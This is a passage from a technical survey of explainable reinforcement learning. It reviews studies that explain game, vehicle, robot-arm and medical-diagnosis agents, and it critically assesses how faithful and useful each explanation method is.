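*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could make this distinction. In its StarCraft II mini-game, two groups of marines defend a base against waves of enemies. The player can control both groups or hand one to the agent. The researchers made the agents fail in about a third of the waves. In one version, if an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter and the number of marines was odd, the agent stopped attacking and moved towards the enemies.

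In XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with it again after studying explanations of recorded games. An example explanation is that the agent would have moved to a different location if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. The model behind these explanations was over 99% accurate on games it had not been trained on.

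After seeing the explanations, participants understood the agent better, made better choices about when to use it, and scored higher. Some also found ways around its faults, such as using their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter. Participants had not improved significantly from playing with the agent before they saw explanations. This makes it less likely that practice caused the later gains, but comparing them with a group that kept playing without explanations would have been a stronger test.

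Explanations did not correct every misunderstanding. Some participants understood an accurate explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail that way. Others saw a few failures and no longer wanted to use the agent. An earlier version of the task had limited success because the agent's behaviour was too complex to explain to a non-expert in about an hour.

Some agents may not follow any general rule that an explanation could teach. Druce and colleagues tried to explain their Amidar agent by examining what it would have done in slightly different situations, but they found no consistent pattern in its responses. They concluded that it had memorised actions for familiar states. Redesigning the display would not have helped people predict what such an agent would do in new situations.

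### When explanations have helped

The StarCraft II explanations gave players information they could use in their next decision. Recent studies have also found benefits when an explanation supplied the information the task required. In the 2025 coffee-making study, for example, images of what the agent expected its surroundings to look like helped people find out why it had failed.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explained the behaviour of robot teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. Their summary lists which robots do each task and which tasks have to come first. The comparison summary shows a separate flowchart for each robot, so people have to work out the cooperation themselves. Twenty participants used both summaries, in varied order, and correctly answered an average of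 4.25 of 6 questions with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. But they rated the new summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, even though they had been told how many questions they got right.

In a second study, 21 people used explanations of when robots would do a task, why they would not, and what they would do next. Robots acting separately do not always finish tasks in the same order, so the new explanations included conditions that *might* apply. The comparison explanations left out these uncertain conditions, which people needed for some answers. With the new explanations, participants predicted the robots' behaviour much more accurately for all three types of question, and this time their ratings were also higher on all seven qualities. Nobody answered without an explanation, so the study measures the benefit of including the uncertain conditions,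 not of having an explanation at all.

Shefin and colleagues found that a view of the whole policy helped people more than information about single states. The agent in their study had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, while an attacker sometimes changed its actions. The researchers divided 270 people among nine groups, which saw the estimated reward and risk in particular states, a graph of the policy, or a graph that included both estimates. Participants predicted what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the target safely.

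| Explanation | Correct, agents without protection | Correct, agents with a safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk in single states | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of the policy | 60% | 74% |
| Graph with reward and risk | 60% | 77% |

The graph accounted for most of the improvement, and adding the estimates to it gained at most about 4 percentage points. This study also had no group without explanations. When participants had to choose the safer agent, high confidence again did not mean high accuracy. In one group that saw graphs, 90% chose correctly and about 45% reported high confidence, compared with 40% and about 53% in a group that saw only single states.

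## Explaining agents that steer vehicles

Unlike people who can study explanations at leisure between games, someone supervising a docking ship has to read an explanation while deciding whether to take over. A passenger in an automated car may want a reason within seconds.

Vehicles also differ from games in their controls and inputs. The controls are usually continuous and depend on each other. For example, the angle of a ship's thruster has no effect if the thruster isn't running. Many vehicles combine a camera image with readings such as speed, so a saliency map of the image or a chart of Shapley values for the readings covers only part of the input.

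### A drone with a camera and flight readings

He, Aouf and Song (2020), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, trained a drone to fly around obstacles to a goal. Ten times a second, the agent receives a depth image, which records the distance to everything in front of the drone. It also receives the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle to it, and the drone's horizontal, vertical and turning speeds. It outputs a forward speed, a climbing speed and a turning rate. The training algorithm, TD3, is a version of DDPG that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. In a simulated field of stones, with goals 70 metres away, the trained drone succeeded about 75% of the time.

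The explanation puts the image and the numbers on the same scale:

1. Convolutional layers turn the depth image into a stack of feature maps, and the network averages each map to a single number.
2. These averages join the six flight readings and feed the final layers.
3. DeepSHAP estimates how much each average and each reading contributed to a command.
4. The program multiplies each feature map A(k) by its credit φ(k) and adds up the results to show which parts of the image mattered:

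Map = Σ φ(k) × A(k)

Grad-CAM uses gradients as weights, but a gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, but the input still accounts for the whole rise, and its SHAP value is 1.

At one moment in a simulated flight, the drone slowed down, climbed and turned right. The explanation attributed all three actions to the image and highlighted the edge of a stone in it. Across 20 flights, the angle to the goal had the largest average effect on the turning rate.

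The accompanying text is easy to misread. DeepSHAP measures credits against a reference situation, here a motionless drone facing a goal 70 metres away with nothing in between, for which the network commands a speed of 3.71 m/s and a slight right turn. The program uses the same reference to choose its words, so "slow down" means slower than 3.71 m/s, not slower than the drone's current speed. At the first step of one flight, the text included "slow down", although a drone that has just taken off is moving slowly.

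He and colleagues judged the explanations by whether they made sense, and they concede that some did not. They did not test the explanations on users or check their faithfulness, for instance by removing the highlighted stone to see whether the drone still turned. They expect the method to be fast enough for use in flight but give no timings.

In the 2020 paper, the researchers used real flights to test the controller but not the explanations. They retrained a simpler version that flew at a fixed height and no faster than 1 m/s. It flew around a real tree and reached its goal, but its commands oscillated, which they had not done in simulation. Hickling and colleagues, who reviewed the version published in 2021, report that the explanations also worked in real flight, but they give no measure of how well.

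### Explaining a ship's five controls

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) explains a PPO agent that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour, starting up to 400 metres from the berth. The agent's nine inputs are the distance to the berth in two directions, the heading error, three speeds (forwards, sideways and turning), the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and whether the ship has hit anything. Its five outputs are the force of a front thruster and the force and angle of each of two rear thrusters.

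The network steers while a linear model tree runs beside it. For each state, the program follows one route through the tree to a linear formula for each control, then calculates how much each input contributed:

Share(input) = (coefficient × value) / Σ |coefficient × value|

Suppose the formula for the front thruster is 2 × sideways distance − 10 × sideways speed + 5. With a distance of 6 metres and a speed of 0.8 m/s, the two terms are 12 and −8, so their shares are +60% and −40%. The constant 5 gets no share, and neither do the tests along the route, although they determined which formula applied. An input of 0 also gets no share, even if the ship is exactly level with the berth and that is why it isn't pushing sideways.

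The tree's advantage is speed, because it needs only a few comparisons and multiplications, while LIME and KernelSHAP run the network many times. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021) applied all three methods to the docking agent in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*. According to Hickling and colleagues' summary, only the trees were fast enough to use while docking, but SHAP gave better explanations when time was not a constraint. The speed result may not apply to DeepSHAP, which needs only one backward pass.

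A tree's fast explanation is useful only if the tree's outputs match the network's. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved the match by making the tree test position and heading first, then obstacles, then speeds. In the table, the error is the average difference between the tree's output and the network's, as a percentage of each control's range.

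| Tree | Formulas per control | Longest route | Error across the five controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 681 | 15 tests | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Later tree, tests in any order | 467 | 16 tests | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Small tree, ordered tests | 100 | 11 tests | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Larger tree, ordered tests | 312 | 12 tests | 1.3% to 2.2% |

The first row comes from a different set of test runs, so it is only roughly comparable. In the other three rows, ordering the tests produced trees that were smaller and more accurate.

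Errors in individual controls can be misleading because the effect of one control can depend on another. A 10° error in a thruster's angle adds a sideways force of about 17 kN when the thruster is pushing with 100 kN, but has no effect when it is off. The researchers therefore also compared the total force and turning effect on the ship. The tree followed the network closely, with occasional jumps where it switched from one formula to another.

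When the original tree steered the ship by itself, it failed about 3% more often than the network. The paper shows sample runs for the later trees, but its text and captions are inconsistent about which trees completed them.

These comparisons measure fidelity. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas also made a limited check of faithfulness. Once the ship had reached the berth, the original tree gave the most weight to the obstacle's distance and direction. The network has no memory, so only inputs that change can explain a change in its output. They found that these two inputs and the turning speed were changing most, while the distance to the berth hardly changed. This supports the tree's explanation for that phase, but not for the approach.

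### Displays for developers and operators

Gjærum and colleagues designed separate displays for developers and operators because a developer can replay a docking in the simulator and examine every step, while an operator on board has other instruments to watch and may have to take over to prevent a collision. The developer's display plots all the inputs, controls and shares over time. The operator's display draws the thruster forces on a picture of the ship and reduces the shares to four bars for distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading.

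The program makes the four bars by adding up the sizes of the shares across the five controls, ignoring their signs. This avoids explaining a thruster's force separately from its angle, but the operator can't tell whether an obstacle made the ship push harder or ease off. A tall speed bar can also be misleading, because it means that speed influenced the controls, not that the ship is moving fast. The researchers recommend testing the displays with users but have not done so.

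An operator also can't tell from the bars when to take over. A warning based on disagreement between the tree and the network might be more useful, since the original tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed. But Gjærum and colleagues also found large differences at the start of ordinary runs, when the ship was still far from the harbour. A simple alarm would therefore also go off during safe approaches, and they did not measure how often.

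Some systems give the operator an explanation before the vehicle acts. Hickling and colleagues describe one such system, COGLE, for drones that deliver supplies in mountainous areas. It marks the risks on a map and explains the chosen route in words, so the operator can change the plan before the flight.

Developers can sometimes use an explanation to fix an agent's behaviour. In a 2021 study that Hickling and colleagues also review, Roth and colleagues converted a small robot's policy into a decision tree. They then modified the policy, without retraining the network, so that the robot oscillated less and got stuck less often.

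### Counterfactuals within a control step

An operator may also ask what would have made the ship act differently. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, used the tree to find an answer quickly. With continuous controls, almost any change in the state changes the action slightly, so the method looks for a small change in the state that produces a large change in the action. It works as follows:

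1. Find the region of the tree that contains the current state.
2. Rank the other regions by how close they are in the tree.
3. Within each nearby region, use its formulas to search for a suitable state.
4. Run the network on that state and report the network's action, not the tree's.

The last step guarantees that the network would take the reported action in the altered state. The tree still determines where the method searches, so the method may miss a closer state. Over 250 states, an explanation took an average of 0.036 seconds for the docking agent and 0.21 seconds for an agent that balances a pendulum. At ten actions a second, only the docking agent's explanation would be ready before the next action, though a person would need longer than either time to read the result.

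The altered state may be physically impossible. The pendulum agent receives the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the pendulum's tip, which always lies on a circle. If the pendulum is 1 metre long and the tip is at (0.6, 0.8), changing only the first coordinate to 0.7 would stretch the pendulum to 1.06 metres. The researchers suggest replacing the coordinates with an angle, or restricting the search to states that keep the length fixed. The docking agent's inputs are also linked, because moving the ship in a fixed harbour usually changes its distance from the nearest obstacle. The study did not test whether the explanations help operators.

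### Speed control in a simulated car

Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, used SHAP to explain a DDPG agent that controls only a car's acceleration. The car drives along a single lane with changing speed limits. The agent's seven inputs are its speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. Its view extends 150 metres ahead. It outputs a number from −1 (maximum braking) to +1 (maximum acceleration). The reward penalises slow driving, energy use, jerky movement and speeding.

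At one point on the test route, the car was travelling at 21.7 m/s where the limit was 33.3 m/s. Its speed had a SHAP value of −0.78, which on its own would lower the agent's output from its average of 0.08 to −0.70. The other six inputs account for the difference between −0.70 and the actual output, so a large negative value for speed does not mean that the car braked.

A chart like this explains one moment. To show a whole drive, Liessner and colleagues plot each input along the route and colour the line by its SHAP value, so a developer can see where an upcoming speed limit starts to affect the acceleration. According to Hickling and colleagues, the car's speed and the current limit had the most influence. This explanation is plausible because it matches what an engineer would expect. To test whether it is faithful, a developer could change an upcoming limit and check whether the car responds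 where the chart indicates.

The inputs also overlap. When only one change of limit lies ahead, the simulator copies its value into the input for the second change. SHAP may then split the credit between two inputs that carry the same information, which could make the upcoming limit look less important than it is.

Researchers have used similar methods on other ground vehicles. Remman and Lekkas, in *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applied SHAP to a small wheeled robot in simulation. Carbone (2020), in *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, found that a tree's scores for a path-following agent looked comparable to SHAP's. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods could still misrepresent how the agent makes its decisions.

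### Attention and readable maps

Some networks contain an attention module, which calculates a weight for each part of the input. Unlike the values in a saliency map, these weights are part of how the network reaches its decision. Hickling and colleagues describe a robot that crosses rough ground and gave the most attention to the nearest edge of a hazard. They also describe XRouting, an agent that chooses routes through city traffic and gave the most weight to the average speed on a road, followed by traffic density. Both sets of weights look sensible, but they do not show whether the information made the agent more or less likely to choose an action. Changing the hazard or the traffic speed would test that.

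Other systems produce a readable map of the car's surroundings. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) review several, including PolarPoint-BEV (2024), which shows the scene from above as a sparse grid. They note that PolarPoint-BEV recognises few types of object and uses fixed distances, which limits the detail it can show.

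How much such a map explains depends on whether it is the driving policy's only input. If it is, and the map omits a pedestrian, a developer can trace a failure to that omission. If the system instead produces the map as a separate output, the policy may have used information that the map doesn't show. Even when the map is the only input, a pedestrian on it may have had no effect on the policy's decision.

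### Explanations for passengers

A passenger has little use for a list of SHAP values. Braoui and colleagues built a driving system that gives a one- or two-sentence explanation when the car seems to go against a passenger's request. The passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. The car drives on a simulated city street with one lane in each direction, traffic lights and pedestrian crossings.

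Two agents, both trained with a variant of DQN, handle the fast and comfortable driving styles. Their eight inputs are the passenger's request, the car's speed, the speed limit, the distance and relative speed of the car in front, the distance and colour of the next traffic light, and the distance to a crossing pedestrian. Once a second, the active agent changes the car's speed by up to 3 m/s or keeps it the same. In 25 test runs for each style, neither agent caused a collision.

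A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, turns the passenger's words into one of the three requests and prompts the passenger to confirm it. It then checks whether the car's action conflicts with the request for a safety reason. If so, it writes an explanation, such as that the car is slowing because it is approaching a traffic light.

The language model receives the request, a description of the action and a summary of the situation, but none of the agent's Q-values or activations, so its text is not tied to the agent's computation. It is instructed to give the most safety-relevant nearby reason. If the agent slowed because of a fault in its training while a red light happened to be near, the passenger would probably still hear about the light.

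The paper gives, as an example of a clear explanation, the system's explanation that the car was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". However, the road has only one lane in each direction and the agent can't steer, so there was nothing to merge into.

The agent may not be using the traffic light even when the text describes the situation correctly. During training, the researchers had trouble getting the agent to stop in the right place, so they made the simulator put an invisible vehicle at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red. The agent could therefore learn to brake for the vehicle in front and ignore the light's colour, much as the Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. "We are stopping for the light" would still be a good answer for a passenger but would mislead a developer trying to learn which input the network uses. The developer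 could test this by changing the light's colour in the agent's input, leaving the invisible vehicle in place, and checking whether the action changes.

Braoui and colleagues tested how well the system interpreted 33 example requests. It got 32 right, but made one serious error, treating a request to stop as a request for comfort. The confirmation question lets the passenger correct such an error, but it also causes a delay in an emergency. The researchers judged the explanations only by reading examples from simulated drives, and found them most useful when the car delayed or overrode a request and less useful for small changes of speed. No passengers took part, so the study does not show whether the explanations would make people feel safer or help them judge when the car is at fault.

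Language models can also drive vehicles themselves. Braoui and colleagues review such systems from 2024 and 2025. One of them, DiLu, reasons about traffic in words, but it responds with delays and produces false statements. SimLingo and X-Driver combine camera images with language, but their developers had validated them only in simulation, and both had trouble responding in real time.

### After an accident

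An accident investigator has more time than an operator or passenger, but can only work from what the vehicle recorded. Hickling and colleagues suggest applying explanation techniques to this data to find the fault, prevent similar accidents and settle insurance claims.

To support a later investigation, the vehicle should save its sensor inputs, its actions and the exact version of the network. An investigator could then run the network again on the same inputs, use slow methods such as KernelSHAP, and test what would have changed the action. A saved explanation is weaker evidence, because a docking tree's shares describe the tree rather than the network, and a message to a passenger records only what a language model wrote about the situation. If the fault came from training, the investigator would also need the training log, which D'BEAST used to trace a simulated car's choices to particular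 mistakes.

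## Explaining agents that move robot arms

If an investigator reruns a robot arm's network on saved inputs and changes one of them, as can be done with a car's network after an accident, the inputs often describe an arm that cannot exist. For example, an arm that moves in a flat plane and has segments of 20 cm and 10 cm holds its gripper 30 cm from the base when both joints are straight. Bending the second joint by 90° puts the gripper 20 cm along and 10 cm to the side, or about 22 cm from the base. If a program keeps the joint angles of the straight arm but fills in the gripper position of the bent one, the network receives inputs for a straight arm that is about 8 cm too short.

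The agent's inputs also depend on its recent actions. Turning the shoulder moves the rest of the arm and any object in the gripper, so an input that seems to explain an action may result from an earlier one.

Another difficulty is that designers often reward an arm only for finishing the task. A common scheme gives −1 at every step until the arm succeeds and 0 afterwards. With γ at 0.98, an agent ten steps from success has a Q-value of about −9.1. This value reflects only a discounted count of the remaining steps, so reward decomposition can't split it into separate components.

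Few studies deal with these problems directly. Hickling and colleagues list six under robot arms, but one is about a crane with a swinging load and another is about a mobile robot in a warehouse.

### Moving a lever with a real arm

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) trained a DDPG agent to turn a lever to a chosen angle with the OpenMANIPULATOR-X, a small, low-cost arm. The agent received 20 numbers as input, including the joint angles and speeds, the gripper's distance from the base of the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It controlled three joints and the gripper. The reward was −1 per step until the lever came within 0.025 radians (1.4°) of the target.

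An untrained agent almost never gets that close, so it has little to learn from. Hindsight experience replay solves this by storing extra copies of each experience with a different target. If the target was 0.8 radians and the lever reached only 0.3, a copy can treat 0.3 as the target, so the attempt counts as a success.

The agent trained for 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a more realistic one, but never on the real arm. In three of five test episodes on the real arm, it pushed the lever too far, and in one of these it then grabbed the lever's base. Remman and Lekkas blame errors in the simulated friction and dimensions.

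The researchers explained one real episode with DeepSHAP, using the other four as reference data. The lever's current and target angles received the most credit, followed by the gripper's distances from the lever. The joint angles received surprisingly little, although three of the four outputs move joints. The researchers suspected that SHAP's assumption that the inputs are independent was wrong. They did not explain any of the three episodes in which the lever went too far, so the study does not show whether SHAP could have helped to diagnose those errors.

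Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, followed up this suspicion with a simpler agent that had eight inputs. They compared KernelSHAP, which calculates marginal Shapley values, with the causal version, which also credits an input for its effects on other inputs. They specified the causal order by hand:

1. The target angle
2. The three joint angles
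3. The gripper's opening and its horizontal and vertical distances from the lever
4. The lever's current angle

The real arm performed 15 episodes, and the researchers explained three moments from two of them.

| Moment | Marginal version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the lever | More credit to the gripper's distances | More credit to the joint angles |
| Grasping the lever | Most credit to the lever's angle | Generally more credit to the joint angles; least to the lever's angle |
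| Pulling the lever | Over half the credit to the gripper's distances for three of the four outputs | More credit to the joint angles |

The causal version therefore counted the indirect effects of the joint angles, which the marginal version leaves out. Remman and colleagues consider this more intuitive, because an agent can hardly control a joint without knowing its position.

### Were the causal credits right?

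No independent test showed that they were. The researchers judged both versions by their own intuition, and the causal order they chose would tend to favour the joint angles regardless of how the network used them. Like the rain sensor that the car's controller ignored, the joint angles can receive causal credit even if the network uses only the gripper's distances. That credit would mislead an engineer who wants to know which readings the network relies on.

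Remman and colleagues call it curious that the lever's angle received the least credit for grasping, since the agent needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They suggest that the method gave some of the angle's credit to inputs earlier in the order. That order assumes that the joints affect the lever's angle, but the lever stays at a randomly chosen starting angle until the arm touches it. Before then, the lever's angle mostly affects the joints, because it guides where the agent moves the arm.

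The software imposed other false links. It required the target angle to have a place in the order, although that angle affects no other input. It also allowed the arm's joints to affect the gripper's opening. The target angle received about the same credit in both versions, which suggests that its place in the order did little harm.

A direct test would give the network false joint angles while a simulated arm moved normally, then repeat this with false distances. The larger drop in performance would show which readings the network depends on more. Until someone runs such a test, the lever studies are evidence that the choice of Shapley value changes the explanation, but this evidence comes from one task and a handful of moments.

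### Stating the chance of success

In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated arm that sorts six objects onto two tables. A DQN uses a camera image to choose whether to grab, drop, move left or move right, leaving the joint movements to conventional software. The explanation compares each action's chance of success. Grabbing an object gives a 59% chance of sorting everything, while moving left gives 38%.

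They proposed three ways to calculate this chance:

- **Memory.** The program records every action in every episode. If the agent took an action 50 times in a certain state and 30 of those were in successful episodes, the chance is 60%. The record grows with every episode.
- **Learning.** The agent learns a chance of success P alongside each Q-value, with the update P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]. Here α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. If P is 0.5, the next P is 0.7 and α is 0.3, P rises to 0.56.
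- **Introspection.** The program converts the Q-value directly, which needs no extra memory: P = (1 − σ) × [½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1]. R is the total reward for completing the task, and σ is the level of randomness in the outcomes of moves. The program cuts off results below 0 or above 1.

The researchers compared all three versions only in a simulated task where a robot walks through six rooms. They used the memory version as the standard and measured how far the other two differed from it. The introspection version had a mean squared error of 0.005 to 0.010, and the learning version had 0.011 to 0.018. As a control, they added random noise to the memory version's figures, which gave errors of 0.017 to 0.027. For one action, the learning version did slightly worse than this control. The memory version is an imperfect standard because it counts the agent's early, clumsy episodes, so it can understate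 what the trained agent can do.

Introspection was the only method run on the robot arm, and the success probabilities it produced there are doubtful. Its formula lowers the probability when the reward is delayed, even if the agent is certain to earn it. At γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that always earns a single reward of 1 after a delay of ten steps has a Q-value of 0.35, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success instead of 100%.

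A second problem is that the last layer of the arm's network is a softmax, which forces the four outputs to add up to 1. Completing the task earns a total reward of 3, so the outputs can't be accurate Q-values. An untrained network that gave every action 0.25 would already produce an estimated 46% chance of success. Cruz and colleagues did not compare the arm's estimated 59% chance of success with how often it finished the task.

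### What people thought of the percentages

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, tested how people respond to such explanations. They recruited 228 people online and analysed the responses of 183, excluding anyone who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw eight robot actions, two of them by the sorting arm. For each action, the program randomly chose an explanation that gave either Q-values or chances of success, and participants rated its usefulness from 0 to 10.

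| Participants | Q-values | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 with little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 with a high level of knowledge | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The non-experts slightly preferred explanations that compared two actions (7.88) to those that gave only one percentage (7.25). The experts preferred the single percentage.

These ratings show that people prefer percentages to Q-values, but participants did not have to predict what a robot would do or decide when to rely on it. One explanation also gave a poor reason for the arm's action. It justified moving right with a 55.1% chance of success, although grabbing an object from the same position had a 60.8% chance. Participants still rated the explanation well above the middle of the scale, perhaps because it did not mention the better option.

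### A warehouse robot that answers questions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Iucci, Hata and colleagues, 2021) combines reward decomposition with generated sentences. The robot drives around a simulated warehouse shared with people, and a DQN adjusts its movement to reduce the risk of harm. Iucci's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (2021), gives a longer account.

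The reward has five parts, based on things such as the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles. A developer can compare the parts for two actions and keep only those needed to justify the choice. The second technique describes the whole policy and groups states by simple labels, such as a safe, warning or critical zone and a slow, medium or fast speed. To answer a question such as "when do you slow down?", the program finds the states where slowing down is the robot's main choice and reduces them to a short logical rule. It might answer, "I slow down when I am in the critical zone, or in the warning zone and moving fast".

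An earlier version of the robot was inefficient because it slowed down too often. Iucci changed the algorithm, and the new version used its actions more evenly. The explanations mostly matched what the developers expected and also exposed weaknesses in the policy. Iucci credits the explanations with building trust, but the results cover the robot's decisions, not people's reactions to them. The results also come from a robot that drives, so they do not show whether five parts of a reward and a few zones could describe an arm's movements.

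### Recovering the arm's dimensions from the agent

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For Robot Arm Control*, Schwaiger, Aburaia and colleagues (2021) looked for physical knowledge in the trained model. Two three-jointed robots learned to pick up and place objects, in simulation and in reality. The researchers then derived the lengths of the robots' segments from what the agents had learned. According to Hickling and colleagues, the highest average error for a segment was 0.25%, or half a millimetre on a 20 cm segment.

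This is good evidence that the learned policy fits the geometry of the arm, but it doesn't show that the network stores the lengths or uses them to choose a movement. In the flat arm described earlier, a researcher could work out both lengths by watching the agent bend the second joint by 90° to reach a point 20 cm along and 10 cm to the side. A researcher could also work them out from a long table of targets and joint angles, even if the table didn't list them. To show that the network uses a stored length, a researcher would have to find it, change it and check that the arm's reach changes to match, much as the Sokoban researchers edited their agents' plans.

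The arm's segment lengths explain little about how an agent makes decisions. Schwaiger and colleagues claim more for their method, which they describe as turning a black box into a white box whose decisions people can interpret. Two agents controlling the same arm would have the same segment lengths even if one gripped objects securely and the other kept dropping them. The lengths also can't explain why an agent picks up one object before another or takes a particular path around an obstacle.

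### Teaching a policy through mistakes

People who work beside a robot arm may learn its policy by watching it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether correcting a robot's mistakes helps people learn its policy, as correcting wrong answers can help pupils learn mathematics. The study used two simulated grid games with known reward functions, not an arm. In one game, a taxi delivers a package and loses 1 point for each move, plus extra points for driving through mud. If the taxi makes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, a viewer can work out that the extra penalty for crossing it is more than 2 points.

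All 39 participants watched correct demonstrations and then did exercises. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Everyone then predicted routes in new situations, and 30 people returned for another test 1 to 1.5 days later.

The results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on either test, in how helpful they found the exercises or in how much effort they reported. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between tests while the other group got worse, and the abstract presents this as a benefit for memory. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes). Only 8 of the 13 people in the second group returned, so the study could also have missed a real benefit.

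### Recent work on robots that handle objects

Explanations of robots often concern systems that plan with explicit rules. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine typical approaches, most of which use representations such as task graphs or planning languages. It describes only one of them as explaining black-box models, and that one uses the linear model trees developed for the docking ship.

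*Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (Oh, 2025) reviews robots that work alongside people, but tests explainable control on cart-pole, not on an arm. A linear policy trained to imitate a neural network had a fidelity of 49%. Cart-pole has only two actions, so if this figure is the share of matching actions, choosing actions at random would do about as well.

Newer controllers also change what counts as one decision. In *ReTrace* (2026), a general-purpose model that takes in text and images controls a real Franka Research 3 arm. The model receives an instruction, two camera views and the arm's current state, and outputs ten movements at once, which cover about a second. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Explaining each number with its own Shapley chart would require 70 charts for about a second of motion.

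*ReTrace* focuses on tracing failures across the stages of a task. This suits robot arms because the cause of a failure often occurs well before the failure itself. If a cup slips while the arm is pouring, the cause may be how the arm gripped it several seconds earlier, which an explanation of the pouring movement alone would miss.

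## Explaining agents that diagnose and treat patients

Researchers can't replay a patient's treatment the way they can replay a game, and this matters much more for agents that treat people than for agents that diagnose them. Requesting a blood test hardly affects an illness, so a full medical record can stand in for the patient. A program looks up each result the agent requests, then compares the agent's diagnosis with the recorded one. But treatment changes the patient, and the record shows only what happened after the dose the doctor gave.

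### Requesting tests one at a time

Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, trained agents to diagnose anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells, and lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The agent begins with no information about the patient. At each step it either requests one item from the record or names a diagnosis, which ends the episode. For anaemia, the set-up is:

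- **State:** 17 numbers, one for each item in the record. An item that the agent has not yet requested has the value −1.
- **Actions:** request one of the 17 items, or name one of eight diagnoses, including "no anaemia" and "inconclusive".
- **Reward:** +1 for a correct diagnosis, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for each new item. Requesting the same item twice costs 1 point and ends the episode.

One patient in the data is a man with a haemoglobin level of 9.0 g/dl. Given the cut-offs that define each diagnosis, an efficient agent would proceed like this:

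1. It requests the haemoglobin level. The cut-off for anaemia is 13 for men and 12 for women, so the patient has anaemia and the agent does not need to know his sex.
2. It requests the average size of the red blood cells. The value is 103, and anything over 100 rules out the types of anaemia with small or normal-sized cells.
3. It requests the level of segmented neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The value is 3.5. If it were 0, the diagnosis in this data set would be "unspecified anaemia".
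4. It names a deficiency of vitamin B12 or folate and earns 1 point.

The other 14 numbers in the state are still −1. Five of the 17 items, such as cholesterol, are irrelevant to anaemia, but there is no direct penalty for requesting them. The agent's only incentives to make fewer requests are a cap on the number of steps and a discount factor of 0.99, which lowers the return by about 1% for each extra request.

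Diagnosing lupus can involve 24 items, some of them invasive, so each request has a cost:

Cost = 1 / (λ × c)

Here c is higher for requests that are quick, cheap and harmless, and λ scales all the penalties. Checking for a fever has a c of 15 and a kidney biopsy has a c of 1. With λ at 9, the agent loses 0.007 points for the fever check and 0.11 points for the biopsy.

The table shows average results over ten runs for the two best agents, both variants of DQN. The number of actions includes the diagnosis.

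| Method | Anaemia: accuracy | Anaemia: actions | Lupus: accuracy | Lupus: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 96.6% | 4.6 | 98.8% | 22.1 |
| Dueling double DQN | 96.3% | 4.8 | 98.4% | 14.4 |
| Dueling double DQN, chosen for accuracy and low cost together | Not tested | Not tested | 96.4% | 9.6 |
| Decision tree that sees every item | 99.96% | – | 99.4% | – |
| Random actions | 12.3% | 1.5 | 17.7% | 4.8 |

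Muyama and colleagues generated 70,000 synthetic patient records for each disease and labelled them with a decision tree for anaemia and a published scoring system for lupus. The agents therefore had to rediscover rules that the researchers already knew, and an ordinary decision tree did this better for both diseases. However, the agents did better than the tree when the training data contained both errors and gaps, as real records do. Most of the anaemia results appeared earlier in *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2023), and the researchers have not yet tested either agent on real patients.

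### Does the sequence explain the diagnosis?

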